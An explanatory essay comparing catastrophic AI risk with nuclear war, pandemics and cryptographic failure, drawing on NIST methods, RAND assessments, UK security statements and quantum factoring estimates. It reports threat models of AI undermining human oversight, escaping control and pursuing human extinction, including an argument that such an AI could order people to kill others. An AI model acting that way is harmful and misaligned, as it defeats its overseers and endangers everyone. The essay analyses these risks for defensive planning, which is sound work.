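# How security practitioners judge catastrophic risk from advanced AI against other threats

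## How security risk is assessed, and why a catastrophe strains the method

Security practitioners find, prevent or assess deliberate threats. They design and break ciphers, look for flaws in software, defend networks and advise governments about hostile states. Many now also have to form a view on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers argue that it could do harm on the scale of a major war, or even end humanity. People might use AI as a weapon, or AI systems might act outside human direction in a way nobody can readily stop. Practitioners disagree about how likely any of this is. They mostly share a method for ranking threats, which they learned on much smaller ones, and part of their disagreement about AI probably arises where that method stops working.

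### Four groups and what they see

Cryptographers design the ciphers that keep messages secret and the digital signatures that show who sent them, and they try to break each other's designs. Progress usually comes as a published attack somewhat faster than the last one. They also see many systems fail even though the mathematics is sound. In *Security in the Real World*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier orders the causes of failure from the mathematics outward to the user, and says that vendors have been making many of the same mistakes since the 1970s.

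Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software and hardware that an attacker could exploit. They work on individual flaws, each with a severity score. They find new ones in products that other people thought were finished, so they tend to distrust any system that no skilled attacker has yet tried to break.

Network defenders keep a particular organization running by reading logs, installing patches (vendors' fixes for known flaws) and cleaning up after intrusions. They have the strongest basis of the four groups for using statistics, because they see a great many attempted attacks, most of which fail, and a few that cost money.

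National security analysts study states and armed groups to judge what a rival wants and can do. The events that worry them most are rare or have never happened, and much of their evidence is partial or secret. An analyst estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange has no record of past incidents to count. Estimating the risk from AI is therefore more like the analyst's work than the defender's, though the analyst knows who the adversary is.

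### The standard method

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard version of the method. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) defines risk as a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. A later companion, *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM stands for enterprise risk management), illustrates the steps with a made-up hospital case.

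The assessor starts with an asset, something whose loss would matter. Here it is the hospital's health information system, which holds about 12,000 patient records. The assessor then identifies the threat, in this case a hacking group that uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For a deliberate attack, the assessor judges the attacker's capability and intent, and then either opportunity (whether the attacker can reach the asset at all) or what NIST calls targeting (how far the attacker has singled out this organization). The assessor also has to name the weakness that would let the group in, because a threat can't do damage without one.

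The hospital's staff estimate likelihood in two parts. They put the chance that the group will target them at 70 percent and the chance that such an attack would succeed at 30 percent, basing the second figure on their own tests and network scans. Together, these give a 21 percent chance of a successful attack. The loss would be about $1.3 million if the attackers destroy the data and $2.5 million if they disclose it. Multiplying each loss by 21 percent gives an exposure of between $273,000 and $525,000. NIST notes that this excludes secondary losses such as lawsuits and departing customers.

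The hospital can now apply controls that lower the likelihood or the harm, such as offline backups or a second login step. Managers then compare the remaining risk with a tolerance that senior leaders set in advance. In one of NIST's examples, a retailer's regional managers may accept website outages of up to four hours for no more than 5 percent of customers. The organization accepts the remaining risk if it falls within the limit. Otherwise, it can add controls, pass some of the cost to an insurer, or avoid the risk by redesigning or abandoning the system. Managers may also renegotiate the limit.

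The early steps produce a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, with which abilities, and against which assets. For example, a bulletproof vest stops bullets very well, but Schneier (2008) observes in *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* that it is a bad trade-off for most people in safe countries. The vest is sensible for a bodyguard because a bodyguard's threat model includes a gunman, while most people's does not.

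A simpler, invented example shows the arithmetic at its best. A company faces a 10 percent chance each year of a ransomware attack that would cost it $20 million, so its expected loss is 0.10 × $20 million, or $2 million a year. A backup system that costs $500,000 a year would halve the chance of a successful attack. That would remove $1 million of expected loss a year, so the company should buy it. Even if the true chance of an attack were only 6 percent, the system would remove $600,000 of expected loss a year, which is still more than it costs. The company can also check its 10 percent estimate against insurers' records and the experience of similar firms.

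Even in this easy case, the expected loss of $2 million doesn't show whether the company can survive a bad year. It loses nothing in most years and $20 million in a bad one, and if it has only $15 million in reserve, one bad year bankrupts it. An average over many years is a poor guide for a company that may not survive that long.

### Putting a catastrophe into the formula

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm that humanity could recover from, on the scale of a major war or pandemic. Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects.

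Suppose, in another invented example, that a government can fund work against one of two threats. Its advisers agree that the first carries an expected loss of $10 billion a year. The second is a catastrophe caused by AI. One adviser puts its probability at 0.01 percent a year and another at 10 percent, and they cannot settle how large the loss would be either. The expected yearly loss from AI then looks like this:

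| Yearly probability | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 percent | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

Depending on the probability and loss assumed, the expected loss from the AI threat can be a hundred times smaller than that from the other threat or a thousand times larger. Even if the loss is fixed at $10 trillion, the ranking reverses at a probability of 0.1 percent a year, so the government's decision depends entirely on whether the true probability is above or below that figure. A network defender could settle a question like this by counting incidents, but no one has a count of AI catastrophes that would separate 0.05 percent from 0.5 percent.

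The size of the loss, which is multiplied by its probability, is just as unstable when the outcome is extinction. Some people would count only the eight billion or so people now alive, while others would add everyone who might have lived afterwards, which can make the loss many orders of magnitude larger. If the count includes future people, almost any probability above zero puts extinction at the top of the list, and that ranking depends more on an ethical view than on security expertise.

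Organizations that distrust such numbers often use bands instead of dollars and percentages, but bands can be too coarse. In NIST's sample scale for accidents and natural events, the lowest band covers events that happen less than once in ten years, so an event expected every twenty years shares a band with one expected every million. For deliberate attacks, the scale has verbal bands with scores from 0 to 100, which NIST warns are judgements and not statistical likelihoods. If one reads the scores as percentages anyway, an estimate of 0.01 percent falls in the lowest band and an estimate of 10 percent in the next one up. With the harm set at the top of the scale, this thousandfold disagreement changes the overall rating by only one step, from "low" to "moderate".

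The scale for harm is also too short for the largest catastrophes. An event counts as "severe or catastrophic" if it leaves an organization unable to perform one of its primary functions. The top band covers several effects of that kind, on an organization or on the whole nation, and there is no higher band for a world war. NIST wrote the guide for federal information systems, invites users to adapt the scales, and cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments, so this limit is hardly a mistake on its part. But a practitioner who applies the scales to AI unchanged will get an answer that looks mild mostly because of the scale.

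Assessments that treat failures as separate events also miss class breaks, in which one flaw defeats every system of the same kind at once. Schneier (2016), in *Class Breaks*, uses door locks as an example. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but a flaw in the design of a hotel's electronic locks can yield a key card that opens all of them, and the person who finds it can publish the software for others to use. Schneier compares the change to going from burglaries and house fires, which strike a few homes each year, to floods and earthquakes, which hit the whole neighbourhood or nobody. In an interview with the security news outlet SecureWorld, he added that repair shops cope with cars because cars don't all break down together.

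Past frequencies are weaker evidence when a class break is possible, meaning that one flaw could defeat every system of the same type. A hotel that goes ten years without a theft through its electronic locks learns very little about the risk in the eleventh. NIST treats the worst-case harm from a single risk as an upper bound on the overall risk, but concedes that the bound may fail when several risks materialize together. Attackers make risk harder still to assess because, as Schneier notes, a person looking for a class break studies the defences and changes course, unlike a flood.

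### Working without frequencies

Practitioners have run into missing frequencies before, and they have several ways of carrying on.

One approach is worst-case analysis, in which practitioners assume the attacker succeeds and consider how bad the result could be. This helps identify what needs protecting, but in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) strongly criticizes using it to decide what to do. He objects that it ignores benefits and can support either side of almost any question. For example, a nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant, power might run short and society might collapse. He also thinks it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more they can imagine. He prefers to estimate probabilities, which is very hard to do for AI.

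NIST quotes a similar argument from the Open Group, an industry standards body, that executives cannot set priorities if they are told only what is possible, and that knowing the odds of a dice roll helps even though nobody can predict the roll. Dice are an easy case, though, because everybody agrees on their odds. Schneier himself allows for extreme caution under real ignorance. He thinks it was reasonable to ground every aircraft in the hours after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because nobody yet knew how large the plot was. But the grounding lasted only days, and information was arriving the whole time. It is much less clear what response is reasonable when the ignorance may last for years.

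Engineers and cryptographers rely more on margins. A lift limited to eight people has a cable that would hold several times their weight. Similarly, a security margin is the gap between the best known attack on a system and an attack that would break it in practice. If a cipher scrambles data in ten rounds and the best known attack defeats a version cut down to seven, the margin is three rounds. This approach is attractive because it requires no estimate of probability. It does require a known way of failing and some measure of the distance to it, and even then a margin that looked ample can prove too small against a new kind of attacker, such as one with a quantum computer. For an AI system that might escape human control, it is hard to say what units one would use to measure that distance.

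Practitioners also rely on expert judgement. In another of NIST's examples, a company's security leaders put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at between 50 and 70 percent, with a mean of 60. They expect an attack to cause a loss of about $2 million, so the company records an exposure of $1.2 million. NIST warns that without supporting data, a badly chosen analysis amounts to "little more than a guess". Its suggestions for improving expert estimates include training people to judge their own uncertainty and comparing old forecasts with what happened. The second practice, which NIST says is rare in cybersecurity, matters most here, but it isn't possible for a catastrophe that happens once or never.

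Experts are also prone to ordinary errors of judgement. Schneier (2008), in *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*, describes the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Practitioners might underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because there are no real examples, or overestimate it because there are plenty of films about one. The probabilities they give in surveys could therefore be biased in either direction.

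An event tree makes an estimate somewhat more disciplined by splitting one large guess into a chain of smaller ones. The assessor lists the steps that must all occur before the harm does, estimates the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities. This works well when each step has its own evidence, as when a company has tested how often its filters catch malicious code. When the evidence is weak, the uncertainty moves into the steps. Five steps at 50 percent each give about 3 percent, and five at 20 percent each give about 0.03 percent. Two careful people could easily differ by that much on every step and reach results a hundredfold apart, though they could see from the tree where they disagreed.

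As a last resort, the people in charge can set a limit on acceptable risk. They declare that the probability of some outcome must stay below a certain level, and refuse any activity that cannot meet that limit. They then do not have to agree on how much a catastrophe would cost, but someone still has to estimate the probability to tell whether an activity complies. This approach also needs an authority that can set the limit. In a company, that is the senior leadership, which can buy insurance, redesign a system or shut it down. No leadership has that authority over a risk to everyone, and any insurer would also be at risk.

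## How large the harm could be: AI beside nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that named pandemics and nuclear war as risks to whole societies and said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside them. Most of the famous signatories were AI researchers and heads of AI companies, but the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who helped invent public-key encryption, and Dawn Song, a leading computer security researcher. Bruce Schneier also signed.

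Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier wrote that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He thinks its risk is similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He had read the sentence as grouping the three dangers together, and had thought the world could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called a really low bar. He conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction".

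The wording does lend itself to his reading. It mentions extinction only for AI, and compares AI with two threats that can kill huge numbers of people and still leave survivors. It also compares priorities, so someone could sign it while believing that the three dangers differ greatly in size. The press release's headline went further by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about size.

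Schneier's estimate was lower partly because he agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that runaway AI probably needs a scientific advance nobody can anticipate, and that more urgent harms, such as inequality and the loss of freedom to governments and companies that use AI, deserve more weight. He also quoted his 2018 book, which argued that most of the risk from driverless cars already exists in internet-connected cars with drivers, and that any new danger would be visible long before it arrived. He still worries about catastrophe, because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to class breaks. The catastrophe he describes therefore resembles his earlier hotel lock example, but with vehicles or weapons instead of doors. This was his position in June 2023, and new evidence could most easily overturn its premise that runaway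 AI is a long way off.

### RAND's six hazards

The US Congress had asked for a fuller comparison the year before. Its Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency to assess six threats, AI among them. The department turned to RAND, a research organization that advises governments on security. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified literature on each threat, gave likelihoods where they thought the evidence allowed it, and graded the evidence. In shortened form, they found:

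| Threat | Main harm | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | Global devastation, possibly extinction | About once in 10 million years for an object 3 km across | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Supervolcano | Damage to climate and ecosystems, social instability | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, weaker on their global effects |
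| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, perhaps billions of indirect ones | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Climate change | Deaths and disrupted ecosystems | Below 1 percent for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death, economic disruption | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, thin for engineered ones |
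| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, might disempower people | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues think the evidence supports a reliable probability of global catastrophe or extinction only for asteroids and supervolcanoes, both of which are very unlikely to cause one. That leaves AI, like nuclear war and pandemics, without a reliable probability, but the harm AI could do is less well understood. Analysts know what a nuclear weapon does to a city because two cities were bombed in 1945 and militaries modelled other nuclear attacks throughout the Cold War. Nobody has a comparable account of what an AI catastrophe would involve.

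### What nuclear war could and could not do

Nuclear war is the usual yardstick for catastrophic harm. Cold War models often projected hundreds of millions of deaths soon after an all-out nuclear exchange between the superpowers, and Willis and colleagues estimate that the economic destruction could reach hundreds of trillions of dollars. They still judge nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction, and they test that judgment against the physical mechanisms by which it might.

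One mechanism is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight. Suppose fifty weapons of 15 kilotons each, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, struck every city with at least ten million inhabitants. Less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere on worst-case assumptions, and less than 10 million on more conservative ones. The asteroid impact behind the mass extinction of 66 million years ago sent up between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes. Nuclear strikes would produce that much only if they hit every city of more than a million people and caused the worst possible fire in each, which Willis and colleagues find implausible.

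The other mechanism is radioactive fallout. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground-level explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Sixty thousand such weapons would cover 150 million square kilometres, about the whole land surface of the Earth. World stockpiles peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most had yields far below a megaton. The two superpowers could have built enough megaton weapons to cover that area, but even then some well-sheltered people might have survived. Willis and colleagues conclude that nuclear weapons could cause extinction only if someone designed and used them with the explicit goal of killing everybody. They quote the climate scientist Alan Robock, who thinks that a severe nuclear winter would leave no civilization but that "we probably couldn't make ourselves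 go extinct that way".

Hellman has estimated the chance of nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, with a range from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the chance stays constant, the probability of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the yearly chance. Over the 77 years to the end of the century, his central figure gives about 54 percent, and the ends of his range give about 21 and 90 percent. These are enormous risks, though a nuclear war probably wouldn't end the species. Nuclear war is also an imprecise benchmark for AI risk, because the estimate of its yearly chance is uncertain by a factor of ten.

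### AI as an accelerant

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as a cause that makes other disasters more likely or worse, and compare it to gasoline poured on a fire. They reason that AI, unlike an asteroid or a virus, has no physical effect of its own. Schneier says that AI acts directly on the physical world, but in his examples too, the damage comes from cars and weapons that people have put under the control of software.

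RAND says AI can add to a catastrophe in two ways. A person who wants to cause one might use AI to do it, or an important system might pursue a goal that differs from what its operators wanted. For nuclear war, Willis and colleagues consider it least likely that a badly designed AI system would launch weapons that no human meant to launch. They think it much more likely that an AI system would give a leader a false warning of attack and that the leader would order retaliation. AI could also encourage a deliberate attack if a government believed, rightly or wrongly, that its sensors and software could find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles before launch.

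The evidence for the pandemic case is weaker. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who took an AI system built for discovering drugs, changed its scoring to reward toxicity, and got designs for possible chemical weapons. Urbina's team said that anyone with modest coding skills and an internet connection could repeat the work, but that making the molecules in a laboratory would be a further barrier, and that somebody with no knowledge of chemistry would probably end up with little of use. A nerve agent doesn't spread from person to person, so the experiment is relevant to pandemics only by analogy. It does show that AI can make the design step easier, and that a process with several hard steps stays hard if only one of them gets easier.

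Economic failures have so far been far below the scale of a catastrophe. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in new trading software. It would take more than 2,000 such losses to reach $1 trillion, the lowest figure in the invented AI example above. Willis and colleagues think that whether such a disruption grew into a global disaster would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems were than on any new ability of the AI. This is close to Schneier's concern about class breaks, and it suggests the same remedy of keeping systems from all failing together.

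In the assessment, "deeply uncertain" is a technical term for situations in which analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the main causes fit together, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. The standard method for ranking threats needs all three. Willis and colleagues still conclude that there is inadequate evidence that AI's influence on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe in the period they studied. They call an AI takeover within a century unknowable, and they find no compelling evidence that one could happen in the next 30 years.

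It is easy to read too much into the 30-year claim. With so little data or modelling available, a lack of compelling evidence that something could happen is only weak evidence that it couldn't. The claim also extends into the 2050s but rests on literature published by 2024, when the assessment's examples of leading models included GPT-4. The assessment is more convincing when it asks what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and complains that the answers have mostly been philosophical thought exercises.

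Other researchers have ranked AI first on similarly thin evidence. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* compares AI with solar flares, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and concludes that AI most likely poses the highest catastrophic and existential risk of the four. The ranking leaves out nuclear war, and the study acknowledges that the literature on such events is speculative. It ranks AI first partly on the grounds that the dynamics of an AI disaster are the hardest to predict. That unpredictability seems to be a good reason for wide error bars, but it doesn't by itself justify ranking AI above a hazard such as a pandemic, which has a long record of killing people.

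### Could AI finish the job?

RAND's later report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took up the narrower question of extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers found that AI could possibly cause human extinction but that it would be extremely difficult. They considered nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction, and pandemics a bigger threat. Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, thinks the answer is better safety measures and planning, not stopping AI research. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns for him than AI doom.

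The figures on nuclear war help explain why extinction is so hard to cause. An AI system that gained control of every warhead would still fall well short of killing everyone. It would need many more weapons, or weapons of a special design, and to build them it would have to direct mines, factories and transport for years without being stopped. A pathogen avoids that problem because it copies itself. But it would have to reach people on remote islands and in sealed shelters, and a disease that killed 99.9 percent of eight billion people would leave eight million alive. An AI system trying to cause extinction would then have to hunt down the survivors, and keep its own machines and power supply running after the people who maintained them were dead.

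This treats extinction as a long project carried out against opposition. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* disputes that assumption, arguing that once humans have lost control, an AI could have billions of years to carry out a plan. The AI wouldn't need exotic technology, because it could order part of the population to kill the rest, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory points to past genocides as evidence of how much killing is possible with simple means once somebody holds power.

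This reply is strong if the AI already rules, so much depends on what "losing control" means. People might lose control of one AI system, meaning that it acts outside their direction and they can't readily stop it, while armies, governments and other AI systems continue to work against it. That system would be far weaker than an AI with the powers of a state and no rivals. The Observatory's argument assumes an AI that already has those powers, while the difficulties described above are mostly obstacles to gaining them. Counting warheads can't settle whether the first kind of failure leads easily to the second. Someone who thinks it does will find the extinction argument persuasive, and someone who doesn't will agree with Vermeer.

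### Where governments place it

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, spent most of his annual threat speech in October 2025 on terrorism and hostile states, and only a small part on autonomous AI (McCallum, 2025, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*). He said MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. He also said the number of people under investigation for state-backed activity had risen 35 percent in a year, and that MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots backed by Iran.

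McCallum raised AI near the end, as one last risk he couldn't ignore. He began with its use today by would-be terrorists, who want help with propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and by states, which use it to manipulate elections and sharpen their cyber attacks. He then turned to future systems that might evade human control. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, and that he wasn't forecasting Hollywood scenarios. AI might never mean anyone harm, he said, but "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

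MI5 reports on its caseload, and a future loss of control over AI has no suspects or plots to count, so the order of McCallum's speech shouldn't be taken as a ranking of threats by size. He gave neither a probability nor an estimate of the damage, but he said that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the UK's AI Security Institute should be thinking about the problem now. That is a modest commitment, but MI5 was under heavy pressure from other threats and didn't have to make it in public.

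The speech led to a question in Parliament, and the House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for the debate in January 2026. The briefing quotes a minister who said that many experts take loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The government had by then promised AI safety legislation but had not published any. The previous Conservative government had already set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. One of its teams works on ways to stop these systems undermining human control, and another works on making them behave as people intend. The institute reported in December 2025 that some of the abilities an AI would need to evade control were improving.

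International texts are similarly cautious. The countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, as the House of Lords Library quotes it, warns of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from unintended problems of control. The signatories called it especially urgent to understand those risks better. Thirty countries at the summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which describes two ways people might lose control. AI systems might actively undermine oversight, or people might stop exercising it because decisions came too fast or because competitors were automating too. The second way doesn't require a hostile AI, and practitioners who have watched staff approve security warnings without reading them will find it easy to imagine. The contributing experts agreed that the AI systems of early 2025 couldn't undermine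 human control, though some showed rudimentary versions of the abilities involved. They disagreed about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

These statements suggest that officials have identified loss of control as something to study, but haven't said whether it ranks above or below a pandemic. They have also avoided taking a position on extinction. The US Act is an exception because it at least defines its terms. *Global Existential Risks*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, quotes the Act's definition of an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", while a global catastrophic risk covers events that could significantly harm civilization or set it back worldwide.

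### From extinction to catastrophe

The choice between those two labels changes the estimates a great deal, even for a threat as familiar as nuclear war. Willis and colleagues reproduce forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from specialists and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests:

| Group | Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction through nuclear war by 2100 |
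|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8 percent | 0.55 percent |
| Superforecasters | 4 percent | 0.074 percent |

The specialists think a catastrophe is about 15 times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters about 54 times. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and by more than seven for extinction. This is roughly what one would expect, because both groups can learn from past wars and crises when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but estimating the chance of extinction also requires judging what would happen to the last survivors, for which there is no historical evidence.

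For AI, moving the question from catastrophe to extinction changes the evidence needed. To judge whether AI could contribute to a catastrophe, researchers can test how much it helps a person plan an attack, or examine how a military uses it to interpret warnings. The answers can be wrong, but security practitioners know how to check them. Those tests cover only the early steps toward extinction. The later steps depend on whether an AI system could gain lasting power over people who were trying to stop it, and on what it would then do.

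The defences differ too. Willis and colleagues list shelters and food stockpiles for nuclear war, and vaccines and faster drug development for pandemics. For AI they recommend safer design, human oversight of dangerous decisions, monitoring after release and the ability to roll a system back. They list nothing for reducing the severity of an AI disaster, and mark recovery as "not applicable" because the possible pathways are too uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with their own view of AI as an accelerant of other threats. The vaccines and drugs on the pandemic list would save the same lives if a criminal had used AI to make the pathogen, and food stocks would be just as useful after a nuclear war that began with a software error.

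Recovery planning is less useful against an AI that stays in control, because the people who would carry out the plan no longer have the power to do so. Even in that case, some measures fall between prevention and recovery. A separate RAND study, commissioned by the UK government and published in July 2025, examines emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system. According to the House of Lords Library, it recommends agreed criteria for detecting such an event, clear procedures at AI companies for escalating it, and fast containment measures. These measures resemble what network defenders already do after an intrusion, and they are worth having whether the feared outcome is a brief disruption or human extinction.

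Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still choose different labels. In 1970 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky joked that if computers took control, humans would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, perhaps as pets. That outcome would not be existential under the US Act's definition, because humans would survive, but it would be under the broader definition, which includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Similarly, Robock's nuclear winter would be a catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt after a few centuries but existential if they never did, even if the war and the number of dead were identical.

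Practitioners can also disagree about which threat a catastrophe should be counted under. Hellman's estimate for nuclear war is 1 percent a year. If false warnings from AI systems raised that to 1.2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a war by the end of the century would rise from about 54 percent to about 61 percent, and AI would cause one war in six. An analyst who classifies catastrophes by their cause would report a 0.2 percent yearly risk from AI, which is more than the 0.1 percent at which AI overtook the rival threat in the earlier budget example. An analyst who classifies them by what kills people would count the whole 1.2 percent under nuclear war and none under AI.

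## Cryptographic failure as the familiar comparison

Many security practitioners have retired a weak cipher or patched a library that handled keys badly, but few have planned for a nuclear war. Cryptographic failure is the loss of the protection that encryption or digital signatures give. It is one of the few threats in their field that could hit almost every organization at once, because web traffic, software updates, passports and private messages depend on the same few algorithms. A flaw in one of those algorithms would be a class break, a failure that affects a whole class of systems rather than a single one. Practitioners can therefore use cryptographic failure as a comparison when someone asks how worried they are about AI.

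### Three ways for encryption to fail

The most sudden failure is a mathematical break, in which somebody finds a fast way to defeat a scheme at the full key size its designers recommended. This happened in 2022 to SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and it had reached the fourth round of NIST's public competition for new standards when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it with an ordinary computer. As *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) explains, they didn't solve the general problem on which SIKE rested. They recovered the key using extra points on a curve, which the two parties had to publish to make the exchange work. A longer key doesn't fix a flaw like that, so SIKE dropped out of the competition. NIST hadn't yet standardized it, and no live system is known to have been harmed.

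Erosion is a slower kind of failure, in which attacks improve while the key size stays the same, so the security margin shrinks. The usual response is a longer key or a planned retirement. RSA encryption with 2048-bit keys is the best current example. Nobody has broken it, but *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break it by a factor of twenty, and NIST has drafted a timetable for withdrawing it. Another example is HAWK, a proposed signature scheme in which an AI system found a weakness in 2026. The weakness reduced the security margin but did not make the full-size scheme breakable in practice.

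In the remaining cases, the mathematics is sound and the fault is in the software or in how people use it. In April 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its models had found vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries. These were coding errors, which developers can patch without replacing the algorithms.

Schneier's *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* explains why secure systems so often fail even when the mathematics is sound. Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, and ten extra bits multiply the attacker's work by about a thousand. Nothing else in computer security favours the defender so heavily. But mathematics "can't actually secure anything", he writes, until somebody turns it into software, runs it on a machine, connects the machine to a network and lets people use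 it, and each of those steps adds weaknesses. He also wrote that AI wasn't advancing cryptography. The HAWK result undercut that remark eight weeks later, but it affected no deployed system, and his larger argument still holds.

The same argument explains why a cryptographer's confidence in a good cipher doesn't carry over to AI. A cipher has a short mathematical core that outsiders can study separately from the rest of the system. An AI model has no known core of this kind, so all of it resembles the part of a secure system that Schneier expects to fail.

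### What Shor's algorithm does

An RSA public key contains a large number, N, which the owner made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. For a 2048-bit key, N has 617 digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) estimates that the best attack with ordinary computers takes about 2^112 operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need roughly 160 million years to carry them out.

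In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer. To factor 35, for example, one can start with a smaller number, say 2, and list the remainders when its powers are divided by 35. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 29, 23, 11, 22, 9, 18 and 1, and then the same 12 repeat. Half of 12 is 6, and the sixth remainder is 29, whose neighbours are 28 and 30. The largest number that divides both 28 and 35 is 7, and the largest that divides both 30 and 35 is 5, so the factors of 35 are 7 and 5. Some starting numbers don't work, in which case one tries another.

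An ordinary computer can do all of this easily except find the period, because for a 617-digit N the list of remainders can be far too long to work through before it repeats. A quantum computer can hold a huge number of exponents in one combined state and calculate their remainders together. It can then use interference, the way waves reinforce or cancel each other, to reveal the period.

Elliptic-curve cryptography works differently but fails for the same reason. Its public key is a point on a curve, which the owner computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. Shor's algorithm recovers that secret number, again by finding a period. Curve keys are popular because they are short. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) equate a 256-bit curve key with a 3072-bit RSA key in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*. This shortness is a disadvantage against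 quantum computers, because a smaller machine can break a shorter key.

Longer keys, the usual remedy for eroding security, don't help much either. By Gidney's estimates, doubling an RSA key from 2048 to 4096 bits would less than double the number of error-corrected qubits an attacker needs (from 1,399 to 2,692) and raise the number of the most resource-intensive operations about sixfold. The key owner's computations would slow down by a comparable factor, so the defender would lose the advantage Schneier describes, in which a longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the owner. At a Heidelberg Laureate Forum panel, Whitfield Diffie, co-inventor of public-key cryptography, asked Adi Shamir, co-inventor of RSA, whether RSA could stay ahead by adding bits. According to the Forum's *How to Keep Secrets in a Post-Quantum World*, Shamir answered that anyone with a secret to keep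 for a century should "please" not use RSA.

Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key, are much less vulnerable to quantum computers because they have no period to find. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, can search 2^128 possible keys in about 2^64 steps. Mothukuri and Parizi therefore say that AES-128 drops from 128 bits of security to 64. But the steps have to run largely one after another, and at a million steps a second they would take more than 580,000 years. *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who considers AES-128 safe against quantum computers and calls this a near-consensus among experts. The danger is mostly to public-key schemes, which computers use to agree on a shared key and to check signatures.

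### How big a machine?

Physical qubits, the basic hardware units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors. Designers therefore combine hundreds or thousands of them into one logical qubit, which corrects its own errors and so makes almost none. Many headlines about quantum computing confuse the number of physical qubits with the number of logical qubits.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. It assumed a flat grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. Under the same assumptions, Gidney's 2025 estimate is fewer than a million qubits, though the computation would take most of a week instead of eight hours. Much of the saving comes from approximate arithmetic, which lets the machine keep about 33 bits of a running result instead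 of all 2,048. Storing idle qubits more densely also reduces the number needed.

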